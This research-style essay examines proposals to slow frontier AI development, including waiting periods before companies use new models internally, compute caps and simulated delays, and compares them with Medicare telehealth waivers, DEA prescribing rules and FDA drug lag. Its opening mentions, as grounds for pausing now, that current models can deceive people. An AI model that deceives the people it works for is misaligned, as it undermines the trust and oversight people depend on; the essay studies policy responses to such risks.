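In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei makes a similar argument for slowing down now. Amodei writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. Current models can, and Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the value of a delay depends on when it begins, because a later pause gives researchers more capable models to study.

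How much an overhang would shorten the time for safety research on the strongest models depends on how fast developers could use it up. Suppose that without a pause the last stretch before superintelligence would take two years. If developers covered the same stretch in six months after a three-year pause, safety researchers would lose 18 months with the strongest models and gain three years with weaker ones. If the need for new data centres and experiments kept the stretch at two years, they would lose no time with the strongest models. Someone who expects the last stretch to take only a few months even without a pause has little to lose from an overhang. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect slow progress near the end without a pause, but expect chips and algorithms to allow rapid progress after one.

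### When only public release is delayed

The dispute about chips doesn't apply to a ban on external deployment, because training continues under such a ban. The gap between the company's best model and the one in public use widens, and the public gets the whole improvement at once when the ban ends. OpenAI has used this reasoning to defend gradual release.

The size of the gap depends on whether each model must wait a fixed time or all models must wait until a fixed date. Suppose a company's best model improves by one point a month in the first year and, as AI speeds up the research, by two points a month in the second. One government requires a three-month wait before each release, while another bans all releases until the end of the second year.

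| Time since the rule began | Gap under a three-month wait | Gap under the two-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 points | 12 points |
| 24 months | 6 points | 36 points |

At the end of the two years, lifting the ban gives the public 36 points at once, while lifting the wait gives it 6. Under the wait, people also keep receiving new models three months late, so tax offices, schools and software companies can adjust as they go. The gap under the wait doubles only because the pace of progress doubles. If progress sped up much more, even a short wait could create a large gap.

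Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists this danger among the ways restraint could backfire, since accumulated progress might harm a society that had not adapted to it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more worried that international restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. He still supports restraint, and in particular "building the brakes", so that governments could slow down if evidence of danger grew. He thinks algorithmic progress seriously limits how long any restraint could last, because any computing power that escapes control becomes more powerful each year.

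### The proposals to pace AI

The proposals of late 2026 aim to slow recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses its best models to build better ones. In his September essay, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to act.

In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the early stage when a model learns from a large body of text, by at least six weeks, from November to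 January. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, chiefly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

The wait restricts only a company's use of a new model in its own research. The company could sell the model to the public in the meantime, so the rule need not add to the stock of unreleased models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version, which forbids any internal use beyond safety testing until a set number of days after the company has registered the model with an auditor. The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang argues that banning this training would produce an algorithmic overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

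The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan calls for a much longer delay. It would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from companies and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes several options for the United States alone, including a rule that companies may use only models at least about nine months old for AI research, and a temporary pause in which companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers.

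Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) praised the idea of waiting periods but considered 60 to 90 days too short. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China, arguing that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

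### What the simulations found

Even the 84-day estimate would be too high if research continued during the waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in the AI Futures Project's latest simulation of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

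Lifland's estimates are similar in scale. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait Lifland assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company could perhaps avoid part of it by improving its models in small steps.

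A much simpler model shows why the delay exceeds the wait but not by much. Let C be the capability of the newest model, measured by how fast researchers can work with its help. Without a wait, dC/dt = gC. With a wait of length L, researchers are using the model from L ago, so

dC/dt = g C(t − L)

Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate r, given by r = g e^(−rL). The next table assumes that capability doubles every six months without a wait (g = 0.116 a month) and has to grow 16-fold. The last column shows how much research would immediately speed up if the government ended the wait and researchers could switch to the newest model.

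| Wait | Time to grow 16-fold | Delay | Rise in research speed when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | | |
| 14 days | 25.2 months | 1.2 months | 5% |
| 60 days | 29.0 months | 5.0 months | 21% |
| 9 months | 42.9 months | 18.9 months | 79% |

For a short wait, the delay is roughly L times the natural logarithm of the growth still to come, here 2.8. Halving the speed of progress would hardly change the delay. A nine-month wait gains about as much time as Amodei hopes for, but it also builds up more pressure, because researchers would be nine months behind their own newest model when the rule ended.

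Even so, this simple model produces no catch-up. Once the wait ends, capability again doubles every six months, the same pace as without a delay, so the company stays permanently behind where it would have been. Research speeds up suddenly only in comparison with the slower pace under the rule. A surge above the no-delay pace would need something else that had kept growing during the wait.

In the AI Futures Project's simulation, computing power keeps building up during a regulatory delay. According to ronbodkin, it grows by a fixed 180% a year regardless of progress in AI. A company delayed by a rule therefore has more chips at each stage of its research than it would have had without the rule, and this small compute overhang shortens the delay. The simulation leaves out the possibility that a slower developer earns less and buys fewer chips, which is how defenders of a pause answer the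 overhang argument. Leaving this out seems reasonable for a 60-day wait but not for a ban of several years.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is a more direct test of the idea that stopping one input achieves little. Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. The simulated company therefore loses only about 5% to 7% of the time it paused pretraining. It may make up the rest by training a better model later, but pretraining may also not have been what limited its progress in those weeks.

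The results are also sensitive to how much AI improves AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI quickly gains "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments to run. ronbodkin built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at the hard-to-measure part of this skill, judging whether a gain on a test will matter in practice. This moves the forecast date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is about five times as large as the one caused by the 60-day wait.

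### Caps on computing power

Waiting periods delay the AI assistants that help with research, while a cap on computing power limits experiments. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, with an independent auditor checking, and then shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year.

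Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why such a cap might do more than a wait. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing that Anthropic would have given its faster researchers. The argument uses a formula for software progress:

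progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research uses 64% of a company's computing. Cutting that share to 15% would leave the research with 0.23 times as much computing, so progress would run at roughly half speed (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52). If a wait made labour, which includes the work of both people and AI, 20% less productive, progress would slow by only about 12%.

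However, a cap of this kind allows a larger jump in research speed when it ends. The company still has all its chips, which it has been using to serve customers. If the government removed the cap overnight, the company could move them back to research and nearly double its speed, without counting any chips it had bought in the meantime. Customers would resist losing their service, which might slow the switch. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by members of the AI Futures Project, favours combining a cap with a wait, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting effects.

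### Overhangs that come from speed

Contrary to the usual argument, Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, argues that slowing AI models would shrink overhangs, which have formed because models improve too fast for users to keep up. He rejects Amodei's reasons for slowing down and notes that a slower pace would also benefit the leading AI companies commercially.

Thompson's example also shows that a model's capability can matter less than the software around it. By his account, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 became far more useful in late 2025 because of changes to Claude Code, the program through which the model writes and runs software. Such improvements can release a capability overhang suddenly without any change in the law. The example also suggests that a ban on deployment would delay this kind of software as well as access to the model, because outside companies would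 have no reason to build it for a model nobody could use.

Slowing AI therefore narrows the capability overhang only if people can keep using existing models while training slows. The AI Futures Project's extreme option, using all computing power to serve customers, would reduce the capability overhang as fast as customers could find uses for the models. The compute overhang would remain, because the same chips could go back to training later.

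### Slow diffusion as a limit on any jump

A jump in AI capability might not cause an equally sudden change in society. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications to advance at different speeds. They argue that organisations have to change how they work before a new method matters much, and that a better method does not make them change much faster.

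Narayanan, in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, uses programming to illustrate four stages. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are the products, early adoption is individuals making simple apps, and full adaptation would be software that people tailor to themselves. A ban on external deployment would allow invention and perhaps some product work to continue, but it would delay adoption and adaptation. When the ban ended, the public would get a much better model but would still have to start those two slow stages from the beginning. This is equivalent to moving a Bass curve to a later date without making it steeper.

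Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent writing allows for more dramatic change but keeps their argument about its speed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will remove these obstacles.

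An essay in reply, *ai is not normal technology*, objects to inferring from gradual effects that AI is a normal technology. Effects that start gradually may not stay gradual, and the early pattern does not show whether they will. The objection has force for AI that can do a whole job. A company that adopts an AI bookkeeper has to reorganise its records, but if the AI can reorganise the records itself, the company may have little to do. If delays lasted long enough for models to gain that ability, the public would receive in one day a product without the reorganisation work that had slowed adoption.

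Slow diffusion also protects against some harms better than others. Large-scale job losses require thousands of firms to change how they work, but one person with a capable model can carry out a cyberattack. If a long ban on a model with strong hacking skills were lifted, the number of firms using it productively might rise slowly while the number of attackers using it rose within days.

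## The Medicare telehealth waivers

No government has yet lifted a long pause on AI, so simulations of one rest on assumed growth rates. Medicare, however, provides real data on what people did when officials suspended an old restriction almost overnight. Medicare is the US government's insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. For two decades it paid for very little telehealth, meaning consultations by video or telephone. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it began paying for far more, and by April telehealth had risen from almost nothing to more than 40% of primary care visits.

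The pandemic began in the same weeks and would have pushed patients towards the telephone whatever the earlier rules, so what looks like pressure released after a long delay may partly be an effect of the pandemic. The case can help separate the two explanations because some patients were never under the Medicare limits and the limits briefly returned in 2025.

### What Medicare paid for before 2020

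Congress authorised Medicare telehealth in 1997, and payments began in 2001. At first, the patient had to be in a clinic or hospital in an area short of health workers, with one clinician present while another joined remotely, according to *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), a paper from ASPE, the research office of the US health department. Congress loosened these conditions over the years, but just before the pandemic a patient generally still had to live in a rural area and travel to a health care facility for the call. The consultation had to be one of about 100 listed services and take place by video, not ordinary telephone. Medicare also paid less for it than for an office visit (Koma, Cubanski and Neuman, *Medicare and Telehealth*, 2021).

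On 17 March 2020 the agency that runs Medicare announced waivers of most of these limits and backdated them to 6 March. Patients in cities could now use telehealth, and any patient could use it from home. The agency added 140 services to the list, let more kinds of clinicians take part, accepted telephone calls for some services and paid the same for telehealth as for in-person visits. The health department also relaxed its enforcement of privacy law for video calls, which helped clinicians whether or not Medicare was paying them.

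The old limits applied only to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays clinicians for each service. Many beneficiaries choose Medicare Advantage instead, in which a private insurer arranges care for a fixed sum per member. These insurers could already pay for telehealth in cities and at home.

### The surge and the fall

ASPE counted primary care visits in traditional Medicare from claims filed by early June 2020. Telehealth made up 0.1% of those visits in February, 43.5% in April and about 30% in May. A later ASPE report, *Medicare Beneficiaries' Use of Telehealth in 2020* (Samson, Tarazi and colleagues, 2021), covered all clinician visits and found that telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, a 63-fold increase.

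Telehealth use began to fall within weeks of its peak, but unevenly across types of care. Samson and colleagues' weekly counts show how much of the peak remained at the end of the year.

| Type of clinician | Telehealth visits in the peak week, spring 2020 | Per week, December 2020 | Telehealth's share of visits, all of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 1,002,000 | 626,000 | 8.3% |
| Mental health specialists | 283,000 | about 250,000 | 38.1% |
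| Other specialists | 669,000 | 374,000 | 2.6% |

Mental health specialists kept nearly nine-tenths of their peak telehealth use, while the other specialists kept little more than half. Most psychotherapy consists of talking, but the other specialists' patients often need an examination, a scan or a procedure.

Telehealth has since settled at about 5% of outpatient visits in traditional Medicare (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*). Across insurers, it has made up a steady 6% to 7% of primary care visits since mid-2023 at clinics that use Epic medical records software (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026, *Telehealth Use for Primary Care Visits Has Stabilized*). Mental health care remains the exception. In a national household survey covering 2021 to 2023, patients made more than 45% of their mental health visits by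 telehealth, compared with 3.3% of all other visits (reported by HealthDay, 2026).

People who watched the surge overestimated how much of it would last. ASPE cites an April 2020 survey of about 300 practitioners, who said telehealth had risen from 9% to 51% of their patient contacts and expected it to settle at 21%. A forecast that treated the first two months after the waivers as evidence of hidden demand would have been even further off.

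The curve also doesn't fit the Bass model, in which the share of people who have adopted a product can only rise. Medicare patients chose between telehealth and in-person care each time they needed a doctor, and most returned to in-person visits once those felt safe. Telehealth use therefore briefly rose far above any plausible path it would have taken without the delay, then fell most of the way back. It is still dozens of times higher than before the pandemic, and the waivers might have caused that lasting increase.

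### Patients whom the limits did not cover

Telehealth was rare before the pandemic even among people who were free of the Medicare limits, which suggests that the limits were not holding back many willing patients. In a 2021 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of insurance claims from 16.7 million people with private insurance or Medicare Advantage, telehealth visits rose from 0.8 a week per 1,000 members before the pandemic to 17.8 in the spring of 2020. This was a 22-fold increase, although their insurers had been allowed to cover telehealth all along.

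The first of those figures gives a rough estimate of how use would have grown without the delay. The 840,000 visits in traditional Medicare in 2019 come to about 25 a year per 1,000 beneficiaries, or 0.5 a week. If traditional Medicare had dropped its limits in 2019 and its patients had behaved like everyone else, the weekly rate might have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 per 1,000. Older people see doctors more often, so the rate would probably have been higher, perhaps by several times. Even then, telehealth would have remained rare, far below 43.5% of primary care visits.

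From 2016 to 2018, Medicare also ran a small trial of telehealth waivers. It offered them to certain groups of doctors and hospitals that had agreed to take responsibility for the total cost of their patients' care. The waivers let these groups bill for telehealth in cities and in patients' homes. Koma and colleagues report that only four groups, 8% of those in the trial, obtained and used the waivers.

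The limits did restrain some use. Samson and colleagues report that telehealth grew 131-fold among urban beneficiaries, to 1,659 visits per 1,000 people in 2020, and 20-fold among rural ones, to 1,112. These figures imply about 13 visits per 1,000 urban beneficiaries in 2019 and about 56 per 1,000 rural ones, whom Medicare allowed to use telehealth from a clinic. Once Medicare waived the limits, urban patients overtook rural ones, probably because larger practices and better internet connections then mattered more than distance from a doctor.

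The Medicare limits may have affected other insurers too, which would weaken the comparison with them. A practice with many older patients gains less from setting up video visits if it cannot bill Medicare for them, and so may not offer them to its privately insured patients either. In that case 0.8 is too low an estimate of the no-delay path.

The size of the surge also varied among cities that received the same waiver on the same day. In April 2020 telehealth made up 73% of traditional Medicare's primary care visits in Boston and 38% in Phoenix. The severity of the local outbreak explains little of the difference. San Francisco had 3.7 COVID-19 hospitalisations per 1,000 beneficiaries and a telehealth share of 60%, while New York had 59.5 hospitalisations per 1,000 and a share of 57%. ASPE suggests that patients' and practices' readiness for telehealth also mattered.

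The main obstacle to telehealth therefore seems to have changed in March 2020. Before then, patients could easily see a doctor in person and doctors earned as much or more that way, so few of either had a reason to switch, and lifting the limits would have done little. By late March both had a strong reason, and the old limits, if kept, would have restricted telehealth in traditional Medicare. Nobody can measure how much use they would have prevented, because Medicare waived them within days. Most of the demand the waivers released had built up over a few weeks, from fear of infection and closed waiting rooms, rather than over the 19 years the limits had been in force.

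The length of a ban on an AI system may therefore be a poor guide to how much its use jumps when the ban ends. The jump could be very large even after a short ban if an emergency prompts the repeal, or small after a long one if the ban ends in an ordinary year and nobody has much reason to change their habits.

Developments after the surge also point to the pandemic as its cause. Koma and colleagues analysed a government survey of Medicare beneficiaries from autumn 2020. Among those whose usual clinician offered telehealth, 45% of Medicare Advantage members and 44% of people in traditional Medicare had used it since July, so use was almost identical once both groups had the same options. Medicare Advantage members later cut back as well, although the rules had not tightened. *Telehealth among Medicare Advantage beneficiaries with and without Alzheimer's Disease* followed members from 2018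 to 2024, matching people with dementia to similar people without it. Use rose sharply and then declined in both groups. It rose slightly more among people with dementia, who might be expected to gain most from staying at home, but they kept little of that extra increase.

### Why the switch took only weeks

Telehealth could expand so fast because people already had almost everything it needed at home. In the 2020 survey, about 70% of all beneficiaries owned a smartphone and 64% owned a computer. Of those who had used telehealth since July, 56% had used only the telephone, 28% only video, and 16% both. The telephone-only share was 65% among users aged 75 and over and 52% among those aged 65 to 74.

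Clinicians were also available. In-person primary care visits in traditional Medicare fell from nearly 7 million a week to 3 million in mid-April, which left doctors with empty appointment slots. Among beneficiaries with a usual clinician, the share who said that clinician offered telehealth rose from 18% before the pandemic to 64% by autumn. Medicare's decision to pay the in-person rate for telehealth removed the financial reason not to offer it.

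This fits uneasily with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations take years to change how they work, because thousands of practices changed within a month. But they made the easiest change available, holding their usual conversations with patients by telephone, and most later reversed it. Harder changes, such as rearranging a clinic's staff and records around remote care, depended on a payment rule that Congress kept renewing for a few months at a time. An AI system that people can use on their own phones could spread as quickly as telehealth did in April 2020, but one that a hospital must first connect to its records would spread more slowly, even in an emergency.

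### Whether patients got more care

If the limits had kept many people from seeing a doctor at all, the waivers should have raised the total number of visits. Telehealth visits that only replace clinic visits leave the total unchanged.

Samson and colleagues found that total visits in traditional Medicare fell 11.4% from 2019 to 2020, because in-person care fell 16.1% and telehealth made up for only part of the drop. Patients received 92% of the telehealth visits at home. However, the 2020 figures are weak evidence of normal demand, since many people were avoiding care of every kind.

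*The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* makes a longer comparison, covering nearly 539 million visits by more than 60 million people over about five years ending in June 2024. It sorts medical specialties into three groups by telehealth adoption and compares the change in total visits, remote and in person together, in each group. After the pandemic began, telehealth made up 5.3% of visits in the low-adoption group and 43.8% in the high-adoption group. Total visits fell by 14% in the low-adoption group and by 18% in the high-adoption group, where a surge of new patients should have been clearest. The specialties also differ in other ways. For example, a shortage of therapists could have limited mental health visits regardless of demand.

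Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact Of Telemedicine On Medicare Utilization, Spending, And Quality, 2019–22*, compared health systems (hospitals and practices under common management). Patients averaged 2.5 remote visits in 2020 in the quarter of systems that used telehealth most, and 0.7 in the quarter that used it least. In 2021 and 2022, patients of the high-use systems made about 2% more visits in total than expected from the change in the low-use systems, and Medicare spent 1.6% more on them. They also went to emergency departments slightly less often.

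The two designs give estimates with opposite signs, but both are small. Nineteen years of limits had not left many people waiting for care that they could get only through telehealth. The waivers mainly changed where patients received care, especially in mental health, and they would mostly have had that care anyway. Mental health is therefore the best candidate for lasting pent-up demand, though the demand was for more convenient visits rather than more of them.

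### The lapse of October 2025

The waivers were temporary, and Congress extended them repeatedly. An extension passed in December 2022 lasted two years, but the next two lasted three months and six months. The last of these expired just before the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025, and most of the old limits came back. Mental health care was largely exempt because Congress had made its telehealth coverage permanent. Treatment for stroke and substance use disorders was also largely exempt.

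Mehrotra and colleagues compared adults' office and telehealth visits in the first 17 days of October with those in July to September, using records from the many health systems that run Epic's software. In traditional Medicare, telehealth's share of visits fell by 24%, so a share of 5% would have dropped to 3.8%. Among Medicare Advantage members, whose insurers could keep paying for telehealth as before, the share fell by 13%.

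The lapse itself probably caused much of the drop in Medicare Advantage, because clinics did not always separate one kind of Medicare patient from another, and nothing else obvious happened in early October to put Medicare Advantage patients off telehealth. The Hospitalist's *Physicians Face Medicare Telehealth Woes Amid Federal Government Shutdown* describes how NYU Langone, a large New York health system, stopped booking new video visits for all Medicare and Medicaid patients, although Medicaid is a separate programme with its own rules. The effect on traditional Medicare was therefore somewhere between 11%, if the Medicare Advantage drop would have happened anyway, and 24%, if the lapse caused all of it. The drop in Medicare Advantage also supports the suspicion that the old limits had held telehealth down outside traditional Medicare before 2020.

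Even a 24% fall left telehealth far above its 2019 level. This was partly because many clinicians kept offering visits they might never be paid for. They expected Congress to restore the waivers and hoped to be paid retroactively. The government's instructions were also confusing. According to Bradley's *Providers* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, the Medicare agency first recommended holding back all claims and then, on 15 October, said that it would pay most claims but not those that depended on the expired waivers. The agency advised clinicians to warn patients that they might have to pay themselves. In several states, including Florida, New York and Washington, telehealth's share fell by nearly 40% or more.

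Because everyone expected the lapse to be short, it cannot show what a permanent return of the limits would do. Over a year without payment, most clinics would probably have stopped offering telehealth, and the decline would have been much larger. The lapse does show that a rule that hardly mattered in 2019 had become important by 2025, since patients and clinics had by then arranged part of their care around telehealth. Taking a technology away from people who use it therefore has different effects from keeping it from people who have never tried it.

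The short extensions probably also kept telehealth use lower than a permanent repeal would have. Mehrotra and colleagues write that clinics had to plan staffing and technology around the possibility that coverage could end with little notice. In the first half of 2025, nearly 30% of clinicians who saw traditional Medicare patients held at least one telehealth visit, but how many would have invested in telehealth under a settled law is unknown.

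Congress ended the shutdown on 12 November 2025 with a law that restored the waivers until 30 January 2026 (National Law Review, *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions*, 2025). The waivers then lapsed again for a few days. The House of Representatives passed a new extension on 3 February, according to the law firm Mintz (2026), and President Trump signed it soon afterwards. The new law extended the waivers until 31 December 2027 and covered the second gap retroactively (Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*).

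Telehealth's share of insurance claims nationwide barely changed around the first lapse. It slipped from 14.7% in September 2025 to 14.5% in October, according to BriefGlance's *Telehealth Utilization Declines Nationwide, Except in Midwest*, then rose to 15.0% in November, according to its *Telehealth Utilization Rebounds in November, Midwest Leads Gains*. These figures are not specific to Medicare, so they cannot show whether the older patients who lost their appointments in October came back to telehealth.

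### Prescribing controlled drugs without meeting the patient

Another American rule limited telehealth for a different reason. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, named after an 18-year-old who died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had obtained it from an online pharmacy, and the doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. The act requires clinicians to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled substances over the internet. These are medicines that the law restricts because people may misuse them, and they include opioids, stimulants such as Adderall, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction.

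The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the act, waived the examination requirement in March 2020. This release was more hazardous than the Medicare waivers because the examination was a safeguard against misuse, not just a condition of payment. It is also harder to study because the act applies to every prescriber, whoever pays for the visit, so no group like Medicare Advantage was free of the rule beforehand.

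#### Stimulants and Done Global

Among people with employer-sponsored insurance, the share who filled at least one stimulant prescription in a year rose from 3.6% in 2016 to 4.1% in 2021, according to a 2023 analysis of insurance claims by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Between 2020 and 2021 the share grew by more than 10% among women aged 15 to 44 and men aged 25 to 44. The increase began before the waiver, and the claims do not show which prescriptions followed a video call. Lockdowns may also have made ADHD symptoms harder to live with, and public awareness of adult ADHD was growing. The timing fits the idea that remote prescribing added to the rise but does not establish how much.

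The clearest evidence of harm comes from Done Global, a Californian start-up that connected patients with clinicians who could prescribe ADHD medicines online. In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute Adderall and other stimulants, as Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done sentenced to six years in prison* reports. A grand jury indicted the company the following month. In July 2026 the court sentenced the founder to six years in prison and a $1 million fine, and Brody to two years in prison.

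According to HHS OIG's *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Sentenced* (2026), Done's founder used the company's software, clinical procedures and way of paying clinicians to unlawfully distribute over 37 million Adderall pills and defraud insurers of more than $12 million. The founder then obstructed the federal investigation. Done also spent over $40 million on social media advertisements, according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026).

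Done was breaking the law even under the waiver, which removed the in-person examination but not the requirement that a prescription serve a legitimate medical purpose. The waiver still made the scheme far easier to run at this scale, because a fraudulent online clinic can sign up customers across the country as fast as it can advertise, while one that has to examine every patient in person is limited by how many it can see. The criminal case moved at an ordinary pace, and the sentences came more than six years after the DEA suspended the rule.

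The case illustrates one danger of abrupt releases, which is that a new company can build its whole business on the suspension of a safeguard. Most clinicians responded to the waivers by telephoning their existing patients, and the speed of the change did little harm there. Neither the number of lawful, useful prescriptions over the same period nor the average effect of the waivers is a good measure of the risk from such a company. The case also doesn't show how common such companies were, or how many of the 37 million pills went to people who would have received them from a careful doctor.

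#### Buprenorphine

By contrast, the evidence on buprenorphine favors telehealth. A 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open* used records from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to compare patients in Kentucky and Ohio who started buprenorphine by telehealth early in the pandemic with patients who started it in person. After adjustment for differences in age, health and other characteristics, the odds of still being in treatment after 90 days were 13% higher for the telehealth group in Kentucky and 19% higher in Ohio. Starting by telehealth was not associated with more nonfatal opioid overdoses.

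Staying in treatment matters because people who stop taking buprenorphine often return to stronger opioids. But the study was observational. People who sought treatment by video may have been more motivated, or have had steadier housing and a working phone, and statistical adjustment can account only for differences that appear in the records. The overdose result excludes deaths. The comparison also covers the first months of the pandemic, before the government abolished the special licence doctors needed to prescribe buprenorphine, so it does not describe remote prescribing under the looser rules that followed.

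The same waiver did good with buprenorphine and allowed serious harm with Adderall because the people who obtain them face different risks. Buprenorphine treats people who are already at high risk of dying from other opioids, and the greatest danger for them is going without it. A person who obtains Adderall without needing it gains little and risks addiction. A regulator who suspended a rule for all AI products at once could expect a similar mix of good and harm.

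#### How the DEA is ending the waiver

The DEA extended its waiver four times. When it announced the fourth extension in December 2025, the agency said it was partly to prevent a backlog of patients seeking in-person appointments. Officials were worried that restoring the examination requirement overnight would lead to a surge of pent-up demand, because everyone who had begun treatment by video would need a doctor's appointment at about the same time.

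The permanent replacement came a year later, in a final rule that DEA (2026) announced on 2 December 2026. Clinicians can keep prescribing controlled medicines to patients they have never examined if they obtain a special registration. The Ryan Haight Act had provided for this registration in 2008, so the agency took 18 years to create it. A basic registration covers drugs in the less restricted legal categories, including buprenorphine. Stimulants such as Adderall require an advanced registration, which is open to specialists such as psychiatrists. Registered clinicians must check state databases of patients' previous prescriptions, which can reveal patients who are getting the same drug from several doctors.

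The rule takes effect in stages. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the starting date but leaves the temporary authority to prescribe in force until 15 August 2027. Pharmacies must begin reporting on these prescriptions in January 2028, and clinicians in January 2032. The agency dropped a proposal to make clinicians check every state's database, after commenters persuaded it that this was impracticable. It also shelved a separate registration for the online platforms that connect patients with prescribers. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists still say some provisions could reduce access to medicines.

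## Drug lag and the faster reviews of the 1990s

The Medicare limits were conditions of payment. An approval law for AI, such as the MONITOR Act now before the US Congress, would work more like the rules for medicines, which bar the sale of a new product until a government agency has reviewed it. The United States made those rules much stricter in 1962 and sped up the reviews in 1992, so its medicines went through a long regulatory delay and then a partial release from it.

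### The 1962 amendments

Before 1962, an American company that wanted to sell a new medicine had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that the medicine was safe. If the agency did not object within 180 days at most, the company could go ahead. In 1962 Congress amended the law to require companies to prove, through well-controlled clinical trials, that a drug also worked. The amendments removed the time limit and let the FDA change or stop tests on people. Applications grew to perhaps hundreds of volumes, according to FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*.

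Congress acted after the thalidomide disaster, in which European mothers who had taken the drug gave birth to deformed babies. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use.

In the following years many new medicines reached Britain first, and critics called the gap drug lag. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, cites earlier figures from Wardell showing that the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971.

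Britain is a useful comparison because its doctors and companies had the same science to draw on. But Britain also began to review new drugs for safety after thalidomide, so the comparison is between a strict system and a lighter one. It may also understate the effect of the American rules, because most new British drugs came from companies with large American sales, which might abandon a drug altogether if US approval cost too much. Another weakness of counting drugs is that a minor variant of an old medicine counts as much as a breakthrough.

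The lag lasted for decades. *The drug lag*, which covers 1977 to 1987, found 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 available only in the United States, a much smaller imbalance than Wardell had found. The average lag was 1.9 years in both 1978–1982 and 1983–1987. Britain was 5.1 years ahead in respiratory drugs and 0.8 years ahead in drugs against infections.

A drug lag that stays at 1.9 years for a decade resembles a fixed waiting period before each release of an AI model. Americans kept receiving new medicines throughout, but they received each one late. The number of drugs held up at any time depended on how many drugs companies were developing and how long each drug waited, so it did not grow year after year as it would have under a ban.

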